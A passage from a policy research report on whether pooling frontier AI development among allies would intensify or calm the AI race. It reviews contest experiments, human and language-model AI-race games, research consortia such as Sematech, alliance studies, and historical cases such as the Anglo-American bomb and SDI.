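The 2010 version of their paper, based on 240 students, found neither effect. In the later rounds of that experiment, two allies who were going to share the prize spent a combined 148 tokens or so, while the theory predicted 50. Allies who were going to fight over it spent about 134, while the theory predicted 18. The published result deserves more weight, but the disagreement is a reason not to assume these effects are large. Neither version found that fighting side by side made allies kinder to each other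 afterwards.

In the same experiment, doubling the prize to 900 tokens roughly doubled everyone's spending. This supports the assumption that a rival will race harder if an alliance makes the rival value winning more, although the experiment doubled the prize for both sides.

### Cooperation inside a group and conflict outside it

Groups can reduce free-riding by letting members punish those who contribute too little. But in an experiment by Abbink and colleagues, which Sheremeta reviews, punishment raised spending to nine times the predicted level. Group members who can talk to one another also coordinate better and fight the other group harder. Groups choose to talk even though they end up with less money. Sheremeta concludes that more cooperation inside groups automatically means more competition between them.

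That is close to what critics of pooling fear, but it follows partly from how economists design the experiments. The contests allow only one kind of effort, so group members can cooperate only by spending more on winning. Allied governments can also cooperate on safety tests or agree to slow down.

Communication between competing groups had the opposite effect in several experiments, where the groups fought less or even stopped fighting. An alliance that shares its plans with China as well as among its members might therefore ease both races, though the students in these experiments had no military secrets to protect.

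### People playing an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, added a choice between speed and safety. They recruited participants online, paired them as rival companies and analysed the decisions of 338. In each round, each player chose safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development advanced a company by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5.

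The payoffs in each round also favoured unsafe moves:

| Your move | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, so it averaged nine. The company in front won 100 points, or both won 50 if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of that company's moves that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

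These rules make restraint fragile. In a nine-round race, two companies that always play safe can expect 59 points each. If one makes a single unsafe move and the other doesn't respond, the first wins the whole prize with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, even under the highest cap. Its expected payoff is about 99 points.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely under a 90 per cent cap than under a 60 per cent one, and that people who disliked risk would make fewer unsafe moves. They found no significant evidence for either prediction. The players' moves depended more on what had happened earlier in the race. When two players were level, the odds that a player who had just played safe would switch to an unsafe move were about 80 per cent higher if the rival had just made an unsafe move.

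After a round in which both players chose the safe move, a player's odds of making an unsafe move fell by about a quarter for each step they were ahead. This gives some support to the idea that an alliance with a longer lead would be more cautious. It also suggests that the rival would become less careful as it fell behind, so pooling could make one side safer and the other more dangerous.

The evidence for the effect of position is weaker than the evidence for copying the rival. The position effect is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they didn't assign players to be ahead or behind.

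The game probably exaggerates how reckless a trailing competitor would be. A company that finishes behind never faces a setback, no matter how many unsafe moves it made, and isn't hurt by the winner's. If uncontrolled AI would harm everyone, a government that was behind would have more reason to be careful than these players did. But it might see the danger less clearly than players who could read the exact percentage on a screen.

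### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game. People had chosen unsafe development 56 per cent of the time in the first five rounds. The models' rates ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. Most of the models kept to a few patterns of play, whereas the people varied widely. However, about half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted no common pattern.

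Pham and colleagues then ran 180 races with three to five companies, all played by copies of one of two small OpenAI models. The table gives the percentage of moves that were unsafe.

| Companies | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 26.8 | 87.0 |
| 5 | 21.9 | 84.0 |

Both models played less safely with four companies than with five, but more safely with three than with four. These differences don't isolate the effect of a merger, because the companies divide a fixed benefit in each round, so adding competitors also makes safe development less profitable. If everyone plays safe, each company earns 0.33 points a round in a three-company race and loses 0.2 points a round in a five-company race.

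The models' instructions had a much larger effect. Telling a model that its company's executive liked risk, instead of disliking it, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured taste for risk made almost no difference to how they played. Pham and colleagues also tested how well Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. Newer models may follow the game better, but anyone using models to predict how governments would react to pooling could get almost any answer by rewording the instructions.

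Neither of these AI-race studies varied pooling. The human players always competed in pairs under the same rules, and the models never had the option of merging. A direct test could use three human players and allow two of them to merge in randomly chosen races. Comparing unsafe moves in races with and without that option would show whether the merged company became more careful and whether the outsider became less careful. The test would also need a disaster that hurt everyone and a merged company that kept both partners' resources.

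### Role-play exercises

Role-play exercises give participants more freedom than laboratory experiments do. In Intelligence Rising, for example, participants act as governments and AI companies over several turns of an imagined future. They can bargain, make threats and break promises. The AI-race game doesn't allow this, and the token contests allow it only in limited forms, such as messages between competing groups. This freedom makes role-play useful for finding problems that planners have overlooked in a pooling arrangement, such as an ally demanding a veto halfway through a project.

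Role-play exercises are much weaker evidence of how often allies would merge or how China would react. A facilitator typically decides what a team's action achieves, so a merger may bring a large lead mainly because the facilitator thinks mergers work. The team playing China may also consist of people who have never worked for the Chinese government and who race because they expect China would. A more informative exercise would run the same scenario many times, with different facilitators, and allow a merger in only half of the runs.

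## Statistical studies of research consortia and military alliances

Enough companies have pooled research, and enough states have formed alliances, for researchers to compare them with those that didn't. Research consortia, in which companies jointly pay for research and share the results, are evidence about the internal race. If members spend less on research after joining, pooling may have slowed the competition between them. Military alliances are evidence about the external race, because a rival can respond to an alliance by arming.

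### When sharing research raises spending

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) showed that companies that share research may spend more on it, even though they no longer have to do everything twice. In the paper's model, two companies sell the same product. Each chooses how much research to do to lower its production cost, and then how much to produce. A spillover of 0.3 means that when one company's research cuts its own unit cost by €1, it also cuts the other's by 30 cents.

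Suppose company A does enough extra research to cut its own unit cost by 1. This hurts B, because A will now sell more, but it also helps B, because B's cost falls by the amount of the spillover. In this market, a company's output responds twice as strongly to its own costs as to its competitor's, so the effect on B's output is proportional to:

2 × spillover − 1

Companies that choose their research separately ignore this effect, while companies that choose it together, to maximise their joint profit, take it into account. If the spillover is above 0.5, A's research helps B on balance, and cooperation leads both companies to do more. If it is below 0.5, cooperation leads them to do less. The full formulas, with s for the spillover, are:

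research if they choose separately = m × (2 − s) ÷ (k − (2 − s) × (1 + s))

research if they choose together = m × (1 + s) ÷ (k − (1 + s)²)

m is the gap between the highest price anyone would pay and the companies' starting cost. k is larger when research gets expensive quickly or when extra sales push the price down a lot. The table shows how much research each company does, using the invented values m = 10 and k = 9. In the last column, the companies also stop competing for customers, as they would after a full merger.

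| Spillover | Separate research, separate sales | Joint research, separate sales | Joint research, joint sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

A full merger leads to more research than a joint laboratory does, because price competition no longer reduces the gains. A merger raises research above the competitive level when the spillover exceeds 0.41.

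Each row assumes that cooperation leaves the spillover unchanged, but a joint laboratory would probably increase it. In a correction published under the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) suggest that fully integrated laboratories could raise the spillover to 1. Two companies that start with a spillover of 0.2 and do 2.6 units of research each would then do 4.0 units each. The formulas give an increase whatever the starting spillover. Allies may therefore do less research if they only coordinate their budgets, but they should do more if they also share all their results.

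Economists welcome the extra research because it makes products cheaper. In AI, it could bring dangerous capabilities sooner. The companies do more research because it has become more rewarding, not because they fear each other, so they move faster even as the pressure between them falls. The model has no outside competitor, so we can't use it to predict how China would react.

### Sematech

Fourteen leading American chipmakers formed the Sematech consortium in 1987, when Japanese companies were taking their customers, to improve their manufacturing technology. Each paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, up to $15 million a year, and the government covered about half of the $200 million annual budget. The members kept their own laboratories and continued to compete with one another. Sematech admitted only American-owned companies and turned down Hitachi's American subsidiary.

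Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, considered two ways the Sematech consortium might have affected its members' research spending. It might have raised spending by committing members to research that would benefit the whole industry but that no company would pay for alone. Or it might have lowered spending by letting members share work that each had been doing separately.

To find out, they compared 71 American chip companies, including six of the 14 members, between 1970 and 1993. They controlled for each company's past research spending, its age, conditions in each year, and lasting differences between companies. Members' research spending, including their payments to Sematech, fell by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales relative to non-members'. A fall of 1.4 points comes to about $300 million a year, or 9 per cent of all research spending in the sample. Since members'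 spending includes the roughly $100 million they paid to Sematech, a $200 million programme seems to have replaced about $400 million of separate research.

This is good evidence for the first link in the optimistic argument, that pooling ends duplication. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a chapter published by the US National Research Council, describes the effect as small and only marginally significant. That seems harsh, since Irwin and Klenow's main estimates are 2.7 to 3.8 times their standard errors, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

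The comparison group is a bigger problem. Members' average spending rose from 10.5 to 11.4 per cent of sales after Sematech began, while non-members' rose more, from 7.4 to 11.3 per cent. Some of the non-members' rise came from new companies with large research budgets, which Irwin and Klenow's method allows for. But if existing non-members spent more because they feared falling behind Sematech, the method would wrongly count their reaction as a saving by the members. That reaction is what we would want to measure in the AI race.

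It is even less clear that the savings gave the members a lead. Their return on sales rose by 5 to 7 percentage points relative to other companies', much more than a 1.4-point saving can explain. The productivity estimates are too imprecise to be useful. American chipmakers did recover against their Japanese rivals in these years, but the dollar was also falling, a trade agreement was limiting Japanese competition, and demand was moving from memory chips to microprocessors. If Sematech only let its members do the same amount of useful research for less money, it did not speed anyone up.

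Sematech also had trouble keeping its results from non-members. At first, companies that developed equipment with its help had to wait a year before selling it to non-members. The equipment makers and the non-members objected, and Sematech dropped the rule in 1991. An AI alliance that depended on suppliers such as ASML could face similar complaints, because suppliers want as many customers as possible.

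### Japan's consortia

Japan's government sponsored 237 research consortia between 1959 and 1992. Sakakibara (1999), in *Knowledge Sharing in Cooperative Research and Development*, studied 155 companies that joined one and 112 similar companies that didn't. Her data covered up to 13 years for each company, from six years before it first joined to six years after.

The effect on research spending depended on the mix of industries in the consortium. A company cut its annual research spending by 34 per cent when it joined a consortium whose members all came from one industry, and raised it by 38 per cent when the members came from very different industries. A consortium with an average mix of members and an average government subsidy raised spending by 13 per cent. Sakakibara (2001), in *The Diversity of R&D Consortia and Firm Behavior*, found the same pattern in 213 companies.

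Her explanation is that similar companies join consortia to share costs, while different ones join to learn from each other. Companies must do their own research to learn from a partner, because engineers who have never worked on lenses will struggle to use what an optics company tells them. Companies from different industries are also less likely to compete for the same customers, so they lose less by helping one another.

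Other studies of spending have less clear results. *Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara 1997) found that companies that often joined consortia spent more on research and were more productive in it. In supplementary results to the published version, Branstetter and Sakakibara (1998) estimate that each consortium a company belongs to is associated with 1.4 per cent more research spending. When they compare each company only with itself in other years, the difference falls below 0.1 per cent. Companies that join many consortia may be ones that would have spent heavily anyway.

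The evidence that members get better results is stronger, though the gains are modest. Sakakibara, in *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan*, reports that joining one more project raised a company's patents per unit of research spending by 4 to 8 per cent. ITIF, an American think tank, puts the gain in research productivity at 13 per cent for companies in later Japanese robotics projects (*Fact of the Week*, 2019).

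How much companies gain from joining a research consortium depends heavily on the comparison. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002) counted patents in the technologies each consortium targeted and compared members with other companies that did a lot of research. In one analysis, members took out roughly 40 to 75 per cent more patents in the first six years, after allowing for how much they had patented before. In a stricter analysis that controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gain was only about 5 per cent.

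Branstetter and Sakakibara found that consortia produced more patents when their members already worked on similar technologies and when the research was basic. Consortia probably did worse when members sold competing products, but that result disappears in some versions of the analysis. Budget size made little difference, and they suggest that a consortium's design matters more, although they had only rough figures for what each company spent.

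Many consortia owned the patents from their joint research. Members' advantage over other companies in patenting shrank as a typical consortium was ending and then grew sharply, probably because some members had waited to patent their discoveries until they could own the patents themselves. If a joint AI project owned everything its members discovered, they might withhold their best ideas from it.

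Sakakibara collected 398 questionnaires from research managers, who reported that the main benefits of consortia were things like training and greater awareness of research. The managers generally didn't think consortia had been critical to their companies' competitive position, and she found no clear relationship between having consortia and an industry's competitiveness. This casts some doubt on the second link, from savings to a longer lead.

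### Which consortia frontier AI resembles

A merger of American AI developers would most resemble Sematech or a Japanese consortium of companies from a single industry. The developers train similar models, sell to the same customers and presumably repeat many of one another's experiments. Sakakibara's figures suggest that they would spend less after pooling.

An allied project that brought together American laboratories, Dutch and East Asian chip-industry companies, and British testers would be closer to a diverse consortium. These partners have a lot to learn from one another and seldom compete directly. The Japanese evidence suggests they would spend more, so adding allies could speed up development even if merging the American laboratories saved money.

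Spillovers between the American laboratories are probably already high. Sakakibara points out that Japanese companies used consortia partly because their researchers rarely changed employers, whereas American researchers carried ideas with them when they moved between companies. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, companies with high spillovers do more research when they cooperate. The data on single-industry consortia suggest the opposite, perhaps because the model assumes that the two companies never duplicate each other's research. For AI, the effect of cooperation on research depends on how much of the laboratories' work is duplicated, which outsiders can't easily see.

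Even if pooling saves money, AI developers may not keep the savings the way Sematech's members could. Advanced chips are scarce, and a laboratory that no longer has to repeat its partner's experiment can use the chips for another one. Sematech's budget was also only about a tenth of what the members in Irwin and Klenow's sample spent on research. A joint project that took over most of its members' work would be far outside the range of these data.

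Pooling safety research looks more promising than pooling all AI development. Much safety research is basic research that is useful to every developer but that nobody sells directly. Companies working separately do too little research of this kind, and consortia work best on it, so a shared safety programme could raise both spending and results. But none of these studies separates safety research from research that makes products more powerful, so this is an inference from how the two kinds of work differ.

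### Whether alliances make rivals arm

Political scientists disagree about whether even the members of an alliance spend less on arms. A state that gains an ally might spend less because it can rely on the ally for some of its protection. But threatened states tend to want both allies and weapons of their own, and some build up their forces to make themselves more attractive as allies.

An ally's reliability seems to affect military spending. In data on military spending and defence pacts from 1950 to 2001, states with democratic allies spent less on their forces, while those with other allies didn't. The researchers attribute this to democracies usually keeping their promises, which lets their partners safely cut back. According to E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?*, the evidence is mixed on whether small allies free-ride on large ones, and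 studies of stationing troops on an ally's territory have variously found lower spending, higher spending and no effect.

The most direct evidence about rivals comes from research on American alliances. An alliance with the United States had a negligible effect on an ally's military spending unless the United States also signalled its support in other ways. When those signals were strong, both the ally and its rivals spent less, which is the opposite of what critics of pooling predict. The rivals may have spent less because an ally that feels safe stops building weapons that alarm its neighbours.

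Something similar could happen in AI if middle powers trusted an American promise of access to the best models and gave up their own frontier projects. Belfield's plan, in which allies can complain or leave, would probably reassure them less than MacAskill's, which gives them data centres and kill switches. But China is racing mainly against American companies, so cancelling a Canadian or European project would do little to calm China if the American one was growing.

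States seem to respond to one another's military budgets. *Alliances as Contiguity in Spatial Models of Military Expenditures* reports that a country tends to spend more on its military when its neighbours do. This fits Richardson's equations, but neighbours' spending may also rise together because they are allies or face the same threat.

If pooling set off a military build-up, the build-up itself could be dangerous. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) studied pairs of rival states between 1816 and 1993. Earlier researchers had looked only at pairs already in a dispute, which left out any arms race that had deterred one. Gibler and colleagues identified arms races separately from disputes, so they could count those cases too. They still found that arms races made disputes and war more likely.

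Hostility between two states might cause both the arms race and the war. Gibler and colleagues used a statistical model to allow for this and again found no sign that arms races deter. They didn't test whether alliances start arms races, so their study is a warning about what could follow if pooling provoked China, but it isn't evidence that pooling would do so.

### The dispute over deterrence

Researchers have studied whether alliances prevent conflict much more often than whether they change rivals' budgets. In *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003), Leeds found that potential attackers were less likely to start a dispute with a state whose allies had promised to defend it.

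In *Do Alliances Really Deter*, Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015) divided history into ten-year windows, noted whether a state formed an alliance in the fifth year, and compared how often conflict occurred before and after. They concluded that defensive alliances tend to provoke conflict. Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* (2015) concludes from their work that alliances do not prevent war, though they may have other strategic benefits.

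Leeds and Johnson replied in *Theory, data, and deterrence* that the deterrent effect survives many of the changes Kenwick and colleagues made to the earlier research design. They argue that the change that alters the result suits a different theory, in which alliances are among the steps that lead rivals towards war. The two sides are partly asking different questions, since an alliance that has been in place for decades may keep the peace even if announcing it caused a crisis. For AI, the announcement could matter more, because the race might end before a new alliance becomes familiar.

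All these studies face a selection problem, since states look for allies when they expect trouble. Suppose 20 of 100 states face tense situations and 80 face calm ones. A tense state's rival has a 30 per cent chance of starting a build-up, and a calm state's rival has a 5 per cent chance, whether or not the state has allies. If 15 of the tense states and five of the calm ones form alliances, build-ups would be expected among the rivals of about 24 per cent of allied states and 7 per cent of unallied ones, even though the alliances had no effect.

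Tense states are more likely to form alliances, so alliances would look very provocative even if they had no effect. Rivals would still start a build-up against 24 per cent of the allied states and only 7 per cent of the others. Even if an alliance cut the chance of a build-up by a third, the rate for allied states would be 16 per cent, more than twice the rate for the others.

Comparing the same states before and after an alliance removes only some of this bias. If states join alliances while tension is rising, conflict may become more frequent afterwards even if the alliance has no effect. If they join at the height of a crisis, tension may then fall by itself and make the alliance look successful.

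Huang's University of Chicago thesis has the same difficulty. States with backup alliances face about a 23 per cent higher risk of a dispute, but states often add these alliances when political tension is already high. The association appears only when the treaties involve deep military cooperation. This could be because deep pooling alarms rivals, but the most worried states may also want the deepest treaties. A student thesis is not strong enough evidence to decide between these explanations.

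Morrow's *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* (2017) offers a way to reconcile the two camps. He argues that both included cases that can't show whether alliances provoke or deter conflict, and reanalyses their data without those cases. His results suggest that alliances provoke conflict only when the potential adversaries have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter it when they do. New alliances may be most alarming when they put states that hadn't thought of each other as enemies on opposing sides.

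The United States and China have a long history of confrontation over Taiwan, so by this reasoning another American alliance would be more likely to deter China than to provoke it. But India, the Gulf states or Brazil could start to see themselves as rivals of an AI pool that excluded them, and some might respond by working with China.

### How far defence pacts can stand in for technology pooling

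A defence pact is a promise that takes effect only if someone attacks, so a rival that doesn't plan to attack loses little by ignoring it. Most forms of pooled AI development have no such condition. The alliance's models improve even if China is peaceful. MacAskill's offer to share profits with countries that stop frontier training is closer to a conditional promise.

Savings from an AI pool are also less likely to reassure rivals than savings from a military pact. When an ally's army makes extra tanks unnecessary, both countries can build fewer of them and look less threatening. In a joint AI project, the allies may each spend less and still produce a more powerful system together. Rivals fear that system, so the lower spending wouldn't reassure them, and it could alarm them if they expected the allies to put the savings into a larger training run.

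Most of the alliance studies also measure disputes and wars, whereas the race argument is about how much a rival invests and how careful it is. China could respond to an AI alliance by doubling its training budget without taking any military action, and a dataset of military disputes would not include this response. The studies of military spending are closer to the question, but annual budgets change slowly compared with a lead of about three months.

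Military alliances are a closer comparison for pooled AI development when they include joint planning, shared bases and peacetime integration of forces, since these increase what the allies can do before any war begins. The comparison is also closer for the political side of pooling, because a rival can learn from an AI alliance, as from a defence pact, who its opponents are and how far they are prepared to support one another. The alliance research is some guide to how China might react to this information, but much less of a guide to how it would react to the models the alliance built.

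## What earlier allied projects did to allies and rivals

Allied governments have pooled strategically important technology several times since 1940, and historians have used declassified papers to study how allies and rivals reacted. We compare five projects: the Anglo-American atomic bomb, a nuclear fleet that NATO planned but never built, allied work on American missile defence, the Intelsat satellite network, and jointly built fighter aircraft. For each, we examine what the allies pooled, whether they stopped duplicating one another's work, whether they agreed on common rules, and what the rival did.

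We also need to ask what the rival would have done if one state had gone ahead alone. If it would have reacted the same way, pooling didn't cause the reaction. We can't be certain, but the timing of decisions and the rival's own records often make one answer more likely.

### The Anglo-American bomb

According to the British Academy's *Chronology*, an official British committee reported in July 1941 that an atomic bomb using uranium was practicable. A year later, the minister in charge advised Winston Churchill to move the design work and its staff to the United States because of the project's scale and cost.

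Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt set the terms in the secret *Quebec Agreement* (1943). They reasoned that the bomb would come sooner if British and American "brains and resources are pooled", and that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would be wasteful in wartime. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell anyone else about it without the other's consent. Nineteen British scientists joined the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where the Americans were designing the bomb.

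According to Arneson's memorandum for the US State Department, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, American and British scientists working on the same problem exchanged all their results, but officials decided case by case what to share about building and running the large plants. Britain also let the American president decide what commercial benefit it would get after the war.

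Duplication fell during the war and returned soon afterwards. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders promised one another "full and effective cooperation". Clement Attlee, Britain's prime minister, thought the promise included help with Britain's planned plutonium reactors. President Truman replied that it covered only basic science. In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear information even with allies.

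In January 1947 Attlee and five other ministers approved work on a British atomic bomb. According to History of Government's *What's the Context?* (2022), the decision went against American wishes, the government could not afford it, and the meeting excluded the ministers responsible for spending. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952.

Attlee argued that Britain was entitled to American help because it had given up its own atomic projects during the war. This resembles the hold-up problem in economics, because an ally that closes its own project has to trust the leader to keep sharing once the emergency is over.

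Britain had uranium ore that the Americans needed. The two countries had agreed in 1946 to split new ore equally, and British stocks piled up while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 they agreed that the United States would get most of the ore and that Britain would get an exchange of information in nine areas in return, though Arneson admits that the Americans shared less than the British wanted. The new agreement also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its right to be asked before the Americans used the bomb. The allies that make chips and chipmaking machines have a similar bargaining position in AI, and Britain's experience suggests that they should agree on what they will get in return before handing anything over.

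By the time Congress lifted the ban in 1958, Britain had exploded a megaton hydrogen bomb, so the United States had little left to gain by keeping secrets from it. Britain later bought American Polaris missiles and fitted its own warheads to them. France developed its weapons separately, and according to the British Academy, the burden on its resources was almost always several times Britain's. This is only a rough guide to what pooling saved, because the two countries' forces differed. Britain still seems to have saved a great deal, though it first had to duplicate the American programme.

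The allies pooled their resources under the Quebec Agreement to help beat Germany to the bomb, but Germany was barely competing. It had decided during the war not to pursue a bomb seriously. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, cites an estimate that the whole German effort involved about 1,000 people (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *David Holloway's Interview*, 2018).

The Soviet Union was the rival that did respond, although it was then fighting on the same side. A Soviet spy sent the British committee's report to Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin ordered a research project in September 1942 and kept it small. In May 1945, the project's leaders were still asking for only 400 more staff at the main laboratory.

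The bombing of Hiroshima changed Stalin's priorities. Two weeks later, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) set up a special committee under Beria to produce a bomb and ordered him to collect more information about foreign atomic work. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the project, most of them miners, prospectors and builders. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design.

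That design leaked partly through Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team and gave Soviet intelligence details of the work there. According to *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb reached Beria's desk in October 1945.

Stalin would almost certainly have started a crash programme even if the United States had built the bomb alone, since a working American bomb prompted it. Holloway thinks that Soviet physicists could have built their own without the stolen information, though more slowly. Fuchs reached Los Alamos because of the pooling agreement, but the American physicist Theodore Hall was spying there too. Pooling probably affected the timing more than the outcome. If British help brought the American bomb forward by some months, it probably brought the Soviet crash programme forward as well.

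The allies also bought uranium ore through a joint agency to try to keep it from their rivals. In December 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. The following year, Soviet geologists found large uranium deposits in the part of Germany their army occupied.

### NATO's Multilateral Force

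The next proposal was meant to prevent an arms race among the allies. Britain had nuclear weapons, France tested one in 1960, and the US government worried that West Germany would want its own. In 1963 the US defence secretary told President Kennedy that eight more countries could have nuclear weapons within ten years.

The United States proposed the Multilateral Force, a NATO fleet armed with nuclear weapons and crewed by sailors from several countries. Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, explains that it was supposed to give West Germany more say over nuclear weapons while ruling out a West German bomb. West Germany and the United States would each pay 40 per cent of the cost, and the other members would pay the rest.

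NATO's proposed nuclear fleet was meant to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, but the Soviet Union's allies saw it as a way of putting them there. The Soviet leadership was less alarmed at first. Selvage (2001), in *The Warsaw Pact and Nuclear Nonproliferation*, uses East European archives to show that Nikita Khrushchev was ready to accept the fleet in October 1963. He wanted a nonproliferation treaty so that he could press China to give up its nuclear programme. In exchange, he would settle for an American promise not to put the weapons under direct West German command.

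Poland's leader, Gomulka, was shocked. He called an emergency meeting of his politburo and telephoned Khrushchev. In *Letter from Gomulka to Khrushchev, Marked 'Final Version'* (Gomulka, 1963), he asked for a conference of East European party leaders to agree on terms for a treaty. Selvage recounts that he also warned that West Germany could use the fleet to blackmail the whole Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. When Khrushchev heard that the letter concerned the Chinese and German questions, he told Gomulka to send it to the Chinese.

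Poland, East Germany and the Soviet Union agreed on a common position only at the end of 1964, after Khrushchev fell from power and China tested a bomb. From then on, they wanted any treaty to ban joint nuclear forces. The Wilson Center also traces Moscow's harder line to Polish and East German objections.

By then the fleet was in trouble for other reasons. Gomulka had pointed out that only the United States and West Germany really wanted it. Britain proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force instead, in which it would pool its missile submarines with some American ones, but its ministers decided Britain needed at least three submarines of its own in case NATO broke up. Neither force came into being. NATO set up a permanent body for nuclear consultation, which gave West Germany a say in nuclear planning but no share in a fleet.

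This made a wider agreement possible. In September 1966 American and Soviet negotiators spent a week in a New York hotel working out wording both could accept. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bans nuclear states from handing over nuclear weapons, or control of them, to anyone else. It allowed NATO to keep its existing arrangements, under which American weapons stay in American custody unless the president releases them in a war. In Alberque's account, the Soviet Union gave up hope of using the treaty to weaken NATO and got guarantees that West Germany would not control nuclear weapons in peacetime.

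The Multilateral Force did not end the duplication of nuclear weapons programs, since Britain and France both kept their own weapons. West Germany never built a bomb, but earlier treaties had forbidden it from doing so.

This is the clearest case of a rival bloc reacting to pooling itself. Poland and East Germany objected to who was joining. The United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, so a few more under purely American control would not have caused this dispute. But the reaction was diplomatic, and the dispute ended in a treaty because the Americans could drop the fleet and reassure their ally in another way. In Belfield's plan for AI, agreements with adversaries come last, when the joint project would be much harder to give up.

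The settlement also depended on reasonably good relations. According to PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025), the Soviet Union still thought NATO's arrangements violated at least the spirit of the treaty, but muted its criticism because it kept its own nuclear weapons on its allies' territory. In 2015, after relations had worsened, Russia told a conference on the treaty that the arrangements violated it.

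### Allied work on missile defence

In March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which aimed to shoot down ballistic missiles, partly with weapons in space. Two years later, his defence secretary invited 18 allied countries to take part. Britain, West Germany, Israel, Italy and Japan signed general agreements.

The United States and its allies pooled very little in the Strategic Defense Initiative. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1990), by the US Congress's auditors, reports 67 foreign contracts in eight countries by March 1989. They were worth $297.1 million, about 3 per cent of the value of all the programme's contracts. Nearly half of the foreign contract money went to Israel, most of it for a single experimental missile-defence system. About 14 per cent of the foreign contract money already committed had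 gone back to American subcontractors and other American organisations.

Britain had asked for a promise of about $1.5 billion in work. By June 1992 it had 25 government-to-government agreements worth $107.3 million in total, according to the British parliamentary record (Hansard, 1992). In the Christian Science Monitor's *Small share of US `star wars' contracts roils Europe*, Ivo Daalder, a defence researcher, said the Europeans resented getting so little work because they felt Washington had won their political support with the lure of huge contracts. He thought they should have expected this, because the United States was never going to share its most advanced technology if it might reach Moscow.

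Some of the exchanges were useful. For example, a Dutch organisation working on electromagnetic launchers shared its experimental data, and the United States leased it equipment. But the allies had no comparable programmes, so there was little duplication to end. The agreements dealt with secrecy, cost-sharing and who owned the results, but did not give the allies a say in whether the United States would deploy the system.

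In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig reconstructs the Soviet response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry. In July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two large research programmes, one mainly on ground-based defences and the other on space weapons. To outside observers, this would have looked like the Soviet Union joining a race.

However, Podvig finds that most of the projects were older than the American programme. The defence industry had used SDI to ask for money. One of the most prominent projects, a satellite meant to carry a laser, dated from 1976. The government brought its first launch forward so far that the industry could supply only a mock-up. After the 1986 summit in Reykjavik, officials removed most of its experiments to avoid damaging the arms talks. It was launched in May 1987, but a software error kept it from reaching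 orbit.

By then the Soviet leadership had lost interest in matching the American programme. Its experts had concluded that prototypes of laser and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000. In 1987 the leadership approved cheaper countermeasures, including decoys, missiles whose engines would burn for less time, leaving the defence less time to hit them, and weapons for attacking American satellites. Most relied on proven technology. These plans stayed largely on paper, but they gave Soviet leaders the confidence to stop insisting on limits to SDI and continue with arms reductions.

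Podvig judges that the whole Soviet response to SDI put no measurable extra strain on the Soviet economy. But SDI made negotiations harder and strengthened the people in Moscow who gained from confrontation. Some of their projects outlived the Soviet Union. One of them, a gliding warhead designed to get past American defences, flew twice in 1990 and again in 2004.

Podvig gives the allies no role in his explanation of the Soviet decision of July 1985, which came four months after they were invited to join. Soviet industry had begun lobbying before the invitation, and Soviet leaders were also worried that Washington would abandon existing arms limits. The programme spent 97 per cent of its contract money at home, so it would have looked much the same to Moscow without any partners.

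Chinese developers and chipmakers might similarly use an allied AI project to argue for subsidies, even if officials in Beijing doubted that the project would work. A project involving many countries might make their argument easier, but a large American project would probably help them nearly as much.

### Intelsat and Intersputnik

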